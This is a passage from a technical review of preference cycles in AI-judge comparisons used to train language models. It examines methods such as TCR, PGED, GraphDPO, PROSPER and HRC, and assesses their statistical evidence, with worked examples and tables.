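In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to a panel of judges. They found that cycles were common in groups of ten responses. When GPT-4o compared answers from Llama 3 70B, 64% of its graphs for a set of coding problems and 38% for a set of mathematics problems contained a cycle. Their method, Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising (PGED), has three steps.

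1. Each judge compares the responses, and PGED adds up the votes. If two judges pick A over B and one picks B over A, the merged graph has an arrow of weight 2 from A to B and one of weight 1 back.
2. PGED runs the same heuristic with weighted wins and losses, then deletes the arrows that point against the resulting order.
3. It ranks each response by the number of others that can be reached from it along the remaining arrows.

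Merging before deletion keeps the vote counts that a majority vote would discard. Suppose three judges agree on five of the leap-year pairs, but two of them pick D over A. A majority vote on each pair would produce the graph from the worked example, with A and B tied for first place. In the merged graph, A has seven winning votes and two losing ones, while B has six and three. The heuristic therefore takes A first and deletes the two votes for D over A, overruling the majority on that pair because so many votes on the other pairs contradict it. If all three judges picked D over A, A and B would tie again.

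The ranking step can also break ties that TCR's scoring leaves. After the deletion, D can be reached from A through B, so PGED recovers the full order A, B, C, D instead of treating A and D as tied. When the heuristic deletes the wrong labels, the same step makes the result worse. PGED then produces the order B, C, D, A, with A alone in last place, while TCR ties A with D.

Hu and colleagues prove that PGED recovers the true preferences with high probability if enough judges make independent errors at a rate below 50%. For ten fully ranked responses and $N$ judges, the guaranteed probability is at least

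$$1 - 90\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is 0.5 minus the flip rate. At a flip rate of 10%, this is below zero, and so guarantees nothing, until there are 57 judges. The experiments used three. PGED may well work with far fewer judges than the proof requires, but the proof is not evidence that it does, and real judges share many of their errors.

An experiment with known answers gives more direct evidence. Qwen2-72B wrote ten responses to each question and then judged them. Removing cycles from its comparisons raised the average score of the chosen responses on five benchmarks from 53.1 to 55.0. Most of the gain came from the coding benchmark HumanEval, where the score rose from 61.0 to 68.9, and the other four each gained less than one point. The model is old, but the result shows that contradictions can help identify a judge's real errors as well as simulated ones.

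### Why sparse comparisons leave little to check

Comparisons can contradict each other only if they form a loop. A schedule that connects all $G$ responses using $E$ different pairs contains $E-G+1$ independent loops, so a schedule with few comparisons has few loops. The table applies this formula to groups of 16 responses.

| Schedule | Pairs compared | Independent loops |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 120 | 105 |
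| Each new response against three earlier ones | 42 | 27 |
| One anchor, then a knockout tournament | at most 29 | at most 14 |
| Neighbours in a circle | 16 | 1 |
| One fixed member of the group | 15 | 0 |

*Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the best, worst and median of the earlier responses. This saves nearly two thirds of the calls and still leaves some loops among the comparisons. *ArenaRL* (2026) compares every response with an anchor to seed a knockout tournament, which it then runs. It uses 30 comparisons in total, at least one of which repeats an earlier pair. Each knockout match forms a triangle with the anchor, so a contradiction can appear, but there may be too few other comparisons to tell which of the three labels caused it.

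*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes two extremes, judging every pair of responses and comparing every response with a single pivot. It notes that using a single pivot makes the scores more consistent than using randomly chosen pairs. But comparisons with a single pivot cannot contradict one another, even if every label is wrong.

The circle of comparisons that *Nemotron 3 Nano* uses is almost as limited. A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce a cycle on about one prompt in 32,768. When a cycle did appear, deleting any one of the 16 labels would break it, and there would be no way to tell from the cycle which one to delete.

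*Nemotron-Cascade 2* went back to comparing every pair of responses, citing signal quality. It does not delete contradictory labels, so any benefit comes from averaging 15 comparisons per response instead of two.

A better schedule cannot fully replace the missing comparisons. *BlitzRank* cites a 2017 proof by Dey that, in the worst case, the number of comparisons needed to find the top of the minimum-disagreement ranking grows with the square of the group size.

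## Does removing contradictions produce a better policy?

Removing contradictions may improve the trained policy a little, but the experiments don't show that the removal causes the improvement. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, policies trained with TCR beat policies trained on win rates in every comparison that TCR's developers report. The margin is usually about one point out of 100, which is small enough to arise by chance between training runs, and some of it may come from how TCR scores ties. PGED gives better evidence that deleting contradictory labels helps judges pick good responses, but its one training experiment doesn't include a policy trained with those labels left in.

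### The TCR training runs

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with GRPO and Qwen3-8B with group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), a variant that computes one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. They drew 1,000 Chinese and English prompts at random from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Qwen3-32B compared every pair of responses in a group. Computing win rates requires the same comparisons, so TCR adds no judge calls, and any improvement over win rates takes almost no extra computation.

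The table shows the GRPO policies' mean scores over five training runs per method. On Arena-Hard, the policy answers hard coding, mathematics and writing prompts, and a judge compares its answers with another model's. MT-Bench and WritingBench give scores out of 10.

| Reward | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 51.6 | 7.58 | 8.44 |
| TCR | 52.9 | 8.06 | 8.56 |

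The policy scored 49.1 on Arena-Hard before training, so win rates improved it by 2.5 points and TCR by 3.8.

GPT-4.1 judged the first two benchmarks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the third. Both judges come from different companies than Qwen3-32B, which lowers the risk that they share all its biases, but models from different companies still make many of the same errors. A policy could raise its scores by learning a style that language models rate highly.

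Style should matter least in the mathematics part of Arena-Hard, and TCR showed no clear advantage there. *Taming the Judge*, the earlier version of the paper, reports mathematics scores with GRPO of 47.2 for TCR and 47.0 for win rates. With GSPO, the scores were 46.0 for TCR and 47.2 for win rates. TCR's lead came mostly from coding, where it scored 52.8 with GRPO and 51.6 with GSPO, compared with 48.8 and 49.4 for win rates.

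### Are the gains larger than chance?

Two sets of training runs with the same method will usually have slightly different means. The t statistic compares the gap between two means with the gap that run-to-run variation would normally produce:

$$t = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_2^2)/5}}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two methods' mean scores, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are their standard deviations. With five runs per method, $t$ has to exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level. TCR's gain over win rates on Arena-Hard has a $t$ of about 2. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 8% of the time. Liu and colleagues would have needed about 11 runs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 1.3 points.

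The gain on first-turn MT-Bench, with a $t$ of about 7, is much harder to attribute to chance. Testing several scores makes it more likely that at least one will show a large gap by chance, but correcting for four scores would raise the threshold to only about 3.2.

Other figures suggest that a one-point difference on Arena-Hard means little. Liu and colleagues report two scores for the win-rate baseline under the same judge prompt, 51.6 in one table and 50.6 in another. If these come from separate sets of runs, repeating the experiment changed the baseline's score by most of the gain claimed for TCR.

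The main Arena-Hard scores also match each method's best result across four judge prompts. In the earlier version, the win-rate method did best with the prompt that asks for ties in doubtful cases, and TCR did best with the short prompt. When both methods used the same prompt, TCR led by 0.6, 1.1, 0.6 and 1.5 points. It also led with each of three judges and at each of four group sizes. These comparisons probably share some training runs, so they are not independent tests, but a method with no advantage would be unlikely to lead in all of them.

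### Where win rates fell behind

The earlier version compared TCR with more methods but ran each only twice. It reported each method's highest score from any checkpoint in either run, which inflates every score and makes small differences between methods unreliable.

| Reward | Arena-Hard, GRPO | MT-Bench first turn, GRPO | Arena-Hard, GSPO | MT-Bench first turn, GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0 | 7.25 | 49.0 | 6.51 |
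| Separate score for each response | 48.5 | 8.00 | 50.0 | 7.33 |
| One ranking of the whole group | 49.7 | 7.36 | 50.8 | 7.40 |
| Win rate | 51.4 | 7.65 | 51.8 | 6.76 |
| Elo | 51.8 | 7.83 | 51.1 | 7.33 |
| TCR | 52.7 | 8.00 | 52.3 | 7.45 |

On first-turn MT-Bench, TCR beat win rates by 0.35 points with GRPO and 0.69 with GSPO. But with GRPO, scoring each response separately, without any comparisons, did as well as TCR. With GSPO, Elo achieved most of TCR's gain over win rates without deleting any labels. The large MT-Bench gain may therefore reflect a weakness of win rates that several other rewards avoid.

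TCR's advantage was less consistent with GSPO. TCR led by only 0.5 points in Arena-Hard win rate and was slightly behind on second-turn MT-Bench (6.78 compared with 6.80) and WritingBench (8.32 compared with 8.37).

### Ties as a possible cause

In the later version, HodgeRank scored 0.9 points higher than win rates on Arena-Hard. Since HodgeRank deletes no labels and matches a win rate that counts each tie as half a win, the difference must come from chance or from the treatment of ties.

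If chance explains the gap, it could easily explain TCR's 1.3-point gain too. If ties explain the gap instead, that would also weaken the case for deletion, because TCR scores ties the same way as HodgeRank.

A win rate that gives no credit for ties can score a response far too low. Suppose the judge cannot rank the leap-year answer B against any of the others, but correctly ranks A over C, A over D and C over D. B has no wins, so its win rate equals that of D, the worst answer, and its advantage is −0.90. Scoring by wins minus losses gives B a score and an advantage of 0.

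Ties are also more common than cycles. On RewardBench 2, about 8% of comparisons ended in a tie. If ties occur independently, 39% of groups of four would contain at least one tie, while 6.7% of Qwen3-32B's groups contained a cycle. How a reward handles ties could therefore affect about six times as many prompts as deleting contradictions would.

### How many prompts could TCR change?

Apart from how it treats ties, TCR differs from win rates only on groups with a cycle. At a CIR of 6.7%, that is 67 of the 1,000 training prompts in each pass through the data. Changing the rewards on so few prompts seems unlikely to make the policy's improvement 1.5 times as large as it was with win rates.

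Larger groups would make the result easier to explain. If Qwen3-32B makes independent errors at the rate its CIR implies, 38% of groups of eight and 91% of groups of 16 would contain a cycle. The size of the groups in the main training runs is unclear, because Liu and colleagues give a maximum of eight responses in the text but 16 candidates in one table.

Cycles might also be more frequent in training, where the responses all come from one policy, but Liu and colleagues measured CIR only on RewardBench 2. Hu and colleagues found cycle rates of 38% for mathematics problems and 64% for coding problems in groups of ten answers from a single model. With independent errors, those rates would correspond to about 4% and 8% in groups of four, close to the values on RewardBench 2. This suggests that answers from one model don't produce many more cycles at the same group size, at least on problems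 with definite answers, though open-ended WildChat prompts may differ.

If deleting contradictions causes the gain, TCR's lead should grow as cycles become more common. The evidence for this is mixed:

- **Group size.** Cycles should be over four times as common in groups of seven as in groups of four. TCR led at every size from four to seven, but Liu and colleagues report that its lead varied, and both methods did best with six responses.
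- **Judge prompt.** TCR's lead was 0.6 points under the prompt with a CIR of 6.7% and also 0.6 points under the one with a CIR of 2.3%.
- **Judge.** In the earlier version, TCR led by 1.3 points on average across three judges. Its largest lead, 2.27 points, came with the smaller judge Qwen3-14B, which fits the idea that deletion helps more when the judge makes more errors.

Liu and colleagues also used the four prompts to argue that TCR is more robust than other rewards. Elo's score had a correlation of −0.60 with CIR, and TCR's had one of −0.06. With four prompts, a correlation has to be above 0.95 or below −0.95 to be significant, so these figures don't show that TCR is more robust than Elo.

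### Deleting or reversing random labels

The best evidence that deletion helps comes from an experiment that deleted labels at random instead of choosing them as TCR does. Liu and colleagues found a cycle, deleted one of its labels at random, and repeated this until no cycles remained. They then scored each response by wins minus losses, as TCR does. In the earlier version, the policy trained with this reward scored 51.6 on Arena-Hard, compared with 51.2 for win rates and 52.7 for TCR.

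Both deletion methods treat ties in the same way, so ties can't explain the 1.1-point gap between them. If the gap is real, TCR's ranking helps it choose which labels to delete. But the scores again come from the best checkpoints of two runs. The gap would also be hard to explain if the groups contained only four responses, because the two methods often do the same thing in groups that small. When a group has a single three-way cycle, for example, TCR is no better than chance at identifying the incorrect label.

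Reversing labels instead of deleting them gave a win rate of 51.0, slightly below the win rates for deletion. Liu and colleagues conclude that reversing a correct label does more harm than deleting it. But their algorithm picks the label to reverse at random, so the experiment doesn't test whether reversing the labels that TCR selects would work.

### The missing comparison at equal judge cost

Liu and colleagues did not compare TCR with repeated judging at the same number of judge calls. A developer deciding how to reduce label noise needs this comparison because, instead of comparing every pair in a group, they could use the same calls to collect several votes on fewer pairs or prompts.

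An experiment with four versions of the reward could separate the effects. Each version would compare all 28 pairs in each group of eight responses and score responses by wins minus losses, so that ties count equally. Each would make 10,752 judge calls per training step.

| Votes per pair | Prompts per step | Contradictory labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | Keep |
| 1 | 384 | Delete |
| 3 | 128 | Keep |
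| 3 | 128 | Delete |

Comparing the first two rows would show the effect of deletion alone. Comparing the second and third would show whether deletion with more prompts beats voting with fewer. The last row would test whether deletion still helps once voting has removed most of the random errors. If it does, a likely reason would be that deletion removes some of the judge's pair-specific errors, which repeated votes can't remove.

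The single-vote versions need three times as many responses from the policy. A fair report would therefore count total compute as well as judge calls, and might add single-vote runs with only 128 prompts. The experiment would need about 11 runs per version to detect a gain of 1.3 points. It should also record how many training groups contain a cycle, and include tasks with checkable answers or human ratings. All the TCR training results so far come from its developers, so a run by another group would be especially useful.

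### Choosing better responses with PGED

Hu and colleagues tested deletion on choosing the best of Qwen2-72B's ten responses to each question, a simpler task than training. Four of the five benchmarks have checkable answers, so the scores depend less on language models' preferences. The table gives the average score of the chosen responses.

| Judge | Contradictions kept | Contradictions deleted |
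|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| The three small judges merged | 54.9 | 57.0 |

Removing contradictions improved the score on every benchmark for every judge and for the panel, 25 comparisons in all. Hu and colleagues give no measure of variation for these scores, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

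The small-judge results also allow a rough comparison between deletion and extra judging. On average, deleting contradictions from one small judge's labels gained 1.2 points without any extra calls. Merging all three judges' labels without deletion gained 2.5 points over the average single judge but took three times as many calls. Deleting contradictions from the merged labels added 2.1 points more. However, three different models can correct each other's errors in ways that three calls to one model cannot, so a comparison between deletion and repeated votes from one model is still missing.

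The gain from deleting labels depends on the method it is compared with. The responses in a cycle can all reach one another along the arrows, so without deletion PGED's ranking rule would tie them, and PGED breaks ties lexicographically. If the versions that kept contradictions used the same rule, they were a weak baseline.

Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to Qwen2-72B's comparisons is a stronger baseline, because it can use contradictory labels without removing them. It averaged 53.9, which reduces deletion's gain from 1.9 points to 1.1. That gain came entirely from the coding benchmark HumanEval, where deletion scored 68.9 and Bradley-Terry 62.8. On the other four benchmarks, both methods averaged 51.6.

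Hu and colleagues also used PGED to rank 30 language models and measured how well its rankings correlated with the AlpacaEval leaderboard, on a scale where 100 means an identical order. Removing contradictions raised the average correlation from 70.7 to 72.5 for a panel of four judges, and by 0.8 to 5.3 points for each judge alone. The order of the steps mattered more, since removing contradictions from each judge's labels before merging the judges' rankings gave only 67.3. This may be because it discarded labels that the other judges would have supported. A language model also scores AlpacaEval, so a higher correlation partly means closer agreement with another AI judge.

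### Training on PGED's choices

PGED's training experiment used supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, so the model learned to imitate chosen responses. Hu and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset and had Qwen1.5-14B write eight responses to each. The three small judges chose one response per prompt with PGED. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on those choices and compared the result with models trained on responses chosen in other ways. In the table, 50% means a model did as well as Llama-2-7B did before fine-tuning.

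| How the responses were chosen | AlpacaEval | LIMA | Koala | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.1% | 58.5% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Longest response | 50.0% | 59.2% | 64.0% | 50.6% |
| ContraSolver, with Qwen2-72B | 51.1% | 59.0% | 63.4% | 50.8% |
| PGED | 53.5% | 60.8% | 65.9% | 52.5% |

PGED did best on all four sets of prompts. It also beat ContraSolver, another method that looks for contradictory labels, by about two points on average, even though ContraSolver used a much larger judge.

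PGED's advantage doesn't show that deletion improved training, because no model was trained on the same judges' choices without deletion. The advantage could come from merging three judges. Picking the longest response produced about 60% of PGED's average gain over random choice, so these tests may reward length, at least in part.

### Training on graphs that start without cycles

Other work trains on comparison graphs without removing noise from them. *Beyond Pairs* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced GraphDPO, which extends DPO from single pairs to groups of responses. GraphDPO places each response in a layer according to its grade. Mathematics answers are split into a correct layer and an incorrect layer, and programs are layered by the share of tests they pass.

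GraphDPO compares each response with all those in lower layers at once. The loss for response $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \in W_i} e^{s_j}\Big)$$

where $W_i$ is the set of responses in lower layers. The score $s_i$ is the scaled log-ratio that the DPO loss computes for each response. With one better and one worse response, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss. If A and B are correct and C and D are incorrect, A's loss compares it with C and D but not with B, so training doesn't force an order on two equally good answers.

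The table compares GraphDPO with three other methods on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH-500, and the programming benchmark APPS. All four methods used eight responses per prompt. The policies were two versions of Qwen3-4B. The GraphDPO results exclude a variant that adds verified solutions to the graph.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
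| DPO on the best and worst response | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| PRO, which ranks all eight in strict order | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

None of these gains come from removing contradictions, because each response has a single grade and comparisons derived from grades cannot form a cycle. GraphDPO assumes clean, consistent input, and Liu, Sun and colleagues say they have not tested it with noisy preferences.

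The results are relevant to TCR because they show how much the treatment of ties can matter. GraphDPO scored 3.6 points higher than PRO on GSM8K, where PRO has to put equally correct answers in an arbitrary order. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to leaving tied responses unordered and to comparing each response with all the worse ones together. The gain is nearly three times TCR's gain over win rates on Arena-Hard, although the benchmarks and training methods differ.

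GraphDPO could in principle learn from an AI judge's labels once another method has removed the cycles. The GraphDPO paper also proposes giving uncertain comparisons a weight between 0 and 1, so that they count for less but are still used. The paper tests neither idea.

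## Are preference cycles always mistakes?

Preference cycles are not always mistakes. A judge that weighs several criteria can apply them all correctly and still prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Deleting one of those labels would discard a valid preference, so some researchers train the policy on cyclic preferences instead of removing them. It is unclear how many of a real judge's cycles are valid, because nobody appears to have run the most direct test on chatbot responses.

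### How a consistent judge produces a cycle

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt. Answer X is thorough, polite and long. Answer Y is short and curt but covers the main steps. Answer Z is warm and chatty but gives the least information. The judge ranks them on three criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X | Y | Z |
| Brevity | Y | Z | X |
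| Friendliness | Z | X | Y |

An AI judge compares answers X, Y and Z in pairs, and in each pair it prefers the answer that wins on more criteria. X beats Y on completeness and friendliness, Y beats Z on completeness and brevity, and Z beats X on brevity and friendliness. The three labels form a cycle, and the judge would return the same labels on every call. This is the Condorcet paradox, which Condorcet described in elections, where voters take the place of criteria.

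The cycle arises because the judge counts how many criteria each answer wins. If the judge instead scored each answer on every criterion and added the scores with fixed weights, each answer would have one total, and preferences based on those totals could not form a cycle.

Weights alone do not prevent cycles. The main judge prompt for TCR, the method that deletes contradictory labels, lists five criteria with weights of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. A judge might award each criterion's full weight to the response that does better on it. Suppose accuracy (30%) ranks three responses as completeness does above, structure and the handling of ambiguity (35% together) rank them as brevity does, and clarity and engagement (also 35%) rank them as friendliness does. Any two of these groups outweigh the third, so the same cycle appears. The prompt calls for a verdict without analysis, so the labels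 don't show how the judge combined the criteria.

If three criteria each ranked three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or 5.6%, would produce a cycle. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles at a similar rate, 4% to 8%, on sets of three responses. Real criteria often agree, which makes such cycles rarer, but a cycle rate of this size does not by itself show that the judge made mistakes.

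### When one number per response is enough

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, worked out when a scalar reward, meaning one number per response, can represent a group's preferences. They require only that if more than half the group prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher reward. Assuming no pair of responses splits the group exactly in half, they prove that such a reward exists if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

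A cycle would require $r(X) > r(Y) > r(Z) > r(X)$, which is impossible. Without cycles or ties, the preferences form a ranking, and any numbers that decrease from top to bottom will fit it. The same argument applies when the majority is taken over criteria or over repeated calls to a judge.

The Bradley-Terry formula constrains the probabilities of preferences as well as their order. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time. A judge that picks A over C only 60% of the time violates the formula without creating a cycle.

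Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that if at least three people rank the responses independently at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. This holds even if the rankings favour some responses, within limits. They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. This may matter little in practice, however, because a single cycle among poor responses is enough to rule out a perfect reward. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, so a scalar reward could still put the fourth first.

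### Training a policy that no rival beats

When no response beats all the others, a developer can look for a policy that wins as often as possible against its most successful rival:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a response from policy $\pi$ is preferred to one from the rival $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, and it exists even when the preferences cycle.

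In the wine example, a policy that always gives X loses every time to a rival that always gives Z. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half the time against that rival, counting a tie as half a win, because it wins with Y, loses with X and ties with Z. The same is true against rivals that always give X or always give Y, so no rival can beat it more than half the time. Liu, Long and colleagues show that if one response beats all the others, the only solution is to give that response every time.

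Self-play preference optimisation (SPPO) approaches this policy in rounds, each time raising the probability of responses that often beat the current policy's other responses. A response's win rate within its group estimates how often it beats them, so training on plain win rates already does something similar. When the policy gives X, Y and Z equally often, their win rates are equal and the policy correctly stays where it is, whereas TCR would push it away from this balance.

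### PROSPER and the worst criterion

SPPO still needs a single verdict on each pair, so the judge has to combine the criteria. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the criteria separate and looks for a policy that does well against any other policy on any criterion.

Taken literally, that goal is too harsh. In the wine example, a rival that can choose both the criterion and the answer holds every policy to at most one win in six. It finds the answer that the policy gives least often, gives that answer itself, and picks the criterion on which it is best. The researchers therefore penalise the rival for drifting from the reference model. For one prompt, a policy's value is

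$$V(\pi) = \min_{k,\,\pi'}\Big[P^k(\pi \succ \pi') + \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big]$$

where $P^k$ is the probability of winning on criterion $k$, KL measures how far the rival is from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of that distance. The policy with the highest value, averaged over prompts, is the Maximum Entropy Blackwell Winner.

The training algorithm, PROSPER, does not need a second model to play the rival. The penalty gives the rival's best strategy an exact formula, which reweights the reference model's responses towards those that beat the policy most often. Training then works as follows:

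1. The policy and the reference model each write responses to a prompt.
2. The judge compares them on every criterion.
3. The algorithm finds the criterion on which the policy does worst against the reweighted responses.
4. It trains the policy towards responses that do well on that criterion.

Suppose that on the worst criterion the policy beats one reference response 80% of the time and another 40% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the second response gets 98% of the weight, while with a very large $\beta$ the two count equally. The experiments used only two samples for these estimates, so in practice the rival was a weighted mixture of two responses from the starting model.

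Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on user prompts from WildChat, with Qwen3-14B as the judge. Each prompt had its own checklist of criteria written by a larger model. The table gives scores from a different judge, GPT-5 mini, on two benchmarks that adjust for style or length.

| Training method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum of checklist scores | 43.9 | 17.2 |
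| PROSPER with one verdict for the whole checklist | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| PROSPER with the reference model as a fixed rival | 45.5 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 46.1 | 37.6 |

PROSPER beat the weighted sum on both benchmarks, but the weighted sum scored responses separately instead of comparing them in pairs, so handling cycles is only one possible reason for the gain. The two simplified versions of PROSPER are better comparisons. Adapting the rival added 0.6 points on Arena-Hard and 4.0 on AlpacaEval, while keeping the criteria separate added 4.1 on Arena-Hard but lost 0.6 on AlpacaEval. The scores don't include any measure of variation between runs.

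The researchers did not train a policy with the cycles deleted, so the results do not show whether keeping cycles works better than filtering them out. PROSPER also does some filtering, since it trains only on the pairs with the largest differences in estimated value. The researchers liken this to removing pairs on which the judge was not confident.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a cycle

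Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the scalar reward and add a second part that can represent cycles. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model gives a pair of responses the score

$$s(y_i, y_j) = r(y_i) - r(y_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

and the logistic function turns this into the probability that $y_i$ wins. The difference in rewards is the Bradley-Terry model, which is transitive: if it favours A over B and B over C, it must favour A over C. In the cyclic term, each response has a vector $v$ of length 1, and the matrix $W$ makes the term change sign when the two responses swap places.

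In two dimensions, the vectors are points on a circle. If we leave out a prompt-dependent scaling factor, the cyclic term is the sine of the angle between them. If Z is at 0°, Y at 120° and X at 240°, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each with a score of 0.87 and a probability of 70%. A fourth answer with a reward two points higher would beat all three, because the cyclic term cannot exceed 1. Without the scalar reward, two dimensions cannot represent both the cycle and an answer that beats everything in it.

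Huang and colleagues first tested HRC on artificial preferences with this structure, in which three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all three. HRC learned these preferences faster and more accurately than a model with only the cyclic term. This confirms that HRC can learn a cycle when the data contain one, but because the researchers built the cycles into the data, the test doesn't show whether real preferences contain them.

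On ordinary preference data, the gains were small. HRC scored 57.6% on RewardBench 2 with Gemma-2B-it as the base model, compared with 56.4% for the best alternative, and 71.0% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 70.1% for Bradley-Terry. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can tell correct responses from incorrect ones, which does not require representing cycles. The theory also requires the vectors to average to zero, but they did not, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking. The extra dimensions could therefore have helped even if the data contained no real cycles.

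The policies were trained with a version of SPPO that changes the weights of HRC's two parts over time. In round $t$, the transitive part has weight $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$. The cyclic part therefore has no weight in the first round and a weight of 0.42 in the third, compared with 1.58 for the transitive part. With preference models built on Gemma-2B-it, the policy trained this way won 46.8% of comparisons on an earlier version of Arena-Hard after three rounds. Plain SPPO reached 40.9% with a Bradley-Terry model and 42.1% with the cyclic-only model. Because the schedule gave most of the weight to the transitive part, a run using only that part of HRC would be needed to show how much the cycles contributed.

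### The case for filtering

Liu and colleagues, who developed TCR, argue that when a judge evaluates a single quality, cycles typically indicate random error. A judge that assesses accuracy consistently, for example, should be able to rank answers by it. With only one criterion, a cycle cannot come from conflict between criteria.

Weaker judges also produce more cycles. Wang and colleagues found more with Llama-3.1-8B than with GPT-4o, and Xu and colleagues found more with GPT-3.5-Turbo than with GPT-4-Turbo. This may suggest that most cycles don't come from judges noticing real conflicts between criteria, since capable judges would probably notice at least as many. But capable judges may also be better at settling on one way to weigh the criteria, which would give them fewer cycles.

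Another result from Xu and colleagues fits both explanations. GPT-4-Turbo's cycle rate was about twice as high when the three responses came from models of similar ability as when the models clearly differed. Responses of similar quality are harder to judge reliably, and each is also more likely to be the best in some respect.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared judging a whole checklist at once with judging each item separately, on 100 held-out prompts. Separate judging produced fewer cycles, as one would expect if combining criteria causes some of them, though narrower questions may simply be easier to answer consistently. Some cycles remained on single items, and these are unlikely to come from conflicts between criteria, which supports filtering. But each verdict was averaged over five calls and both orders, which should also have removed much of the random error.

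The argument about single qualities does not fully apply to TCR's experiments, because the main judge prompt used five criteria. Liu and colleagues concede that TCR may remove valid preferences when cycles are genuine. They suggest looking for cycles that recur consistently across samples, but leave this to future work.

### Judging the cycles again

A more direct test is to find triples of responses that form a cycle, judge each of the three pairs many more times in both orders, and see whether the majority verdicts still form a cycle. The majorities must count only the new judgments, because the developer chose these triples for forming a cycle in the original ones.

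Suppose a judge's underlying ranking is correct, but each call picks the better response in a pair only 80% of the time. With one call per pair, three responses produce a cycle 16% of the time. With 15 new calls per pair, the majority vote among them is wrong only 0.4% of the time, so about 0.4% of the cycles would remain. If the judge instead has a stable cyclic preference and each call matches it 80% of the time, about 99% would remain.

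Near-ties can produce cycles by chance. If the judge has no preference among the three responses, the new majorities will form a cycle 25% of the time, however many calls the developer makes. Counting only large majorities, such as 12 out of 15, almost eliminates these accidental cycles. It would also miss nearly three quarters of the stable cycles in this example, so a real test should use more than 15 calls.

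A cycle that persists across repeated calls with clear majorities is very unlikely to come from random error around one ranking. It could be a Condorcet cycle or the result of a pair-specific error, since both would persist from call to call. To tell them apart, the developer could ask the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion. If every criterion gives a consistent ranking and the rankings combine into the cycle, the judge may have made no mistake. If the cycle persists on a single criterion, a pair-specific error is more likely.

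The closest published study is *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026). Seven open-weight models compared 50 items in each of four sets, choosing the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a car accident, the larger city or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model judged every pair repeatedly, with four wordings of the prompt and the items in both orders.

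The researchers tested whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. If it could, then whenever A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A's win rate against C must be at least as high as the larger of those two win rates. The language models broke this rule significantly on every set of items, even with the wording and order held fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

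This rule is stricter than a ban on cycles. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time and A beats C 60% of the time, the choices break the rule without forming a cycle. A single ranking could also produce these choices if the judge found A and C unusually hard to compare, but the noise model excludes this possibility by assuming that errors follow the same pattern for every item. The study therefore does not show what share of cycles would persist.

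Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings from one call to the next. If a judge followed each row of the wine table in a third of its calls, it would prefer X to Y in two thirds of them, and likewise Y to Z and Z to X, so the cycle would persist even though individual verdicts varied. On the sacrifice dilemmas, this explanation fitted GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts, with the equivalent of about four rankings. But for Gemma 3 12B, the equivalent was only one ranking on the jokes, cities and isotopes, where it had also broken the rule, so switching between rankings cannot explain every violation.

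The results for cities and isotopes are the hardest to interpret as valid preferences. Each city has one population and each isotope has one half-life, so a correct order exists and any cycle must contain an error. At least some of a judge's stable inconsistencies are therefore mistakes, and repeating the comparisons would not remove them.

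## Should doubtful labels be dropped, softened or corrected?

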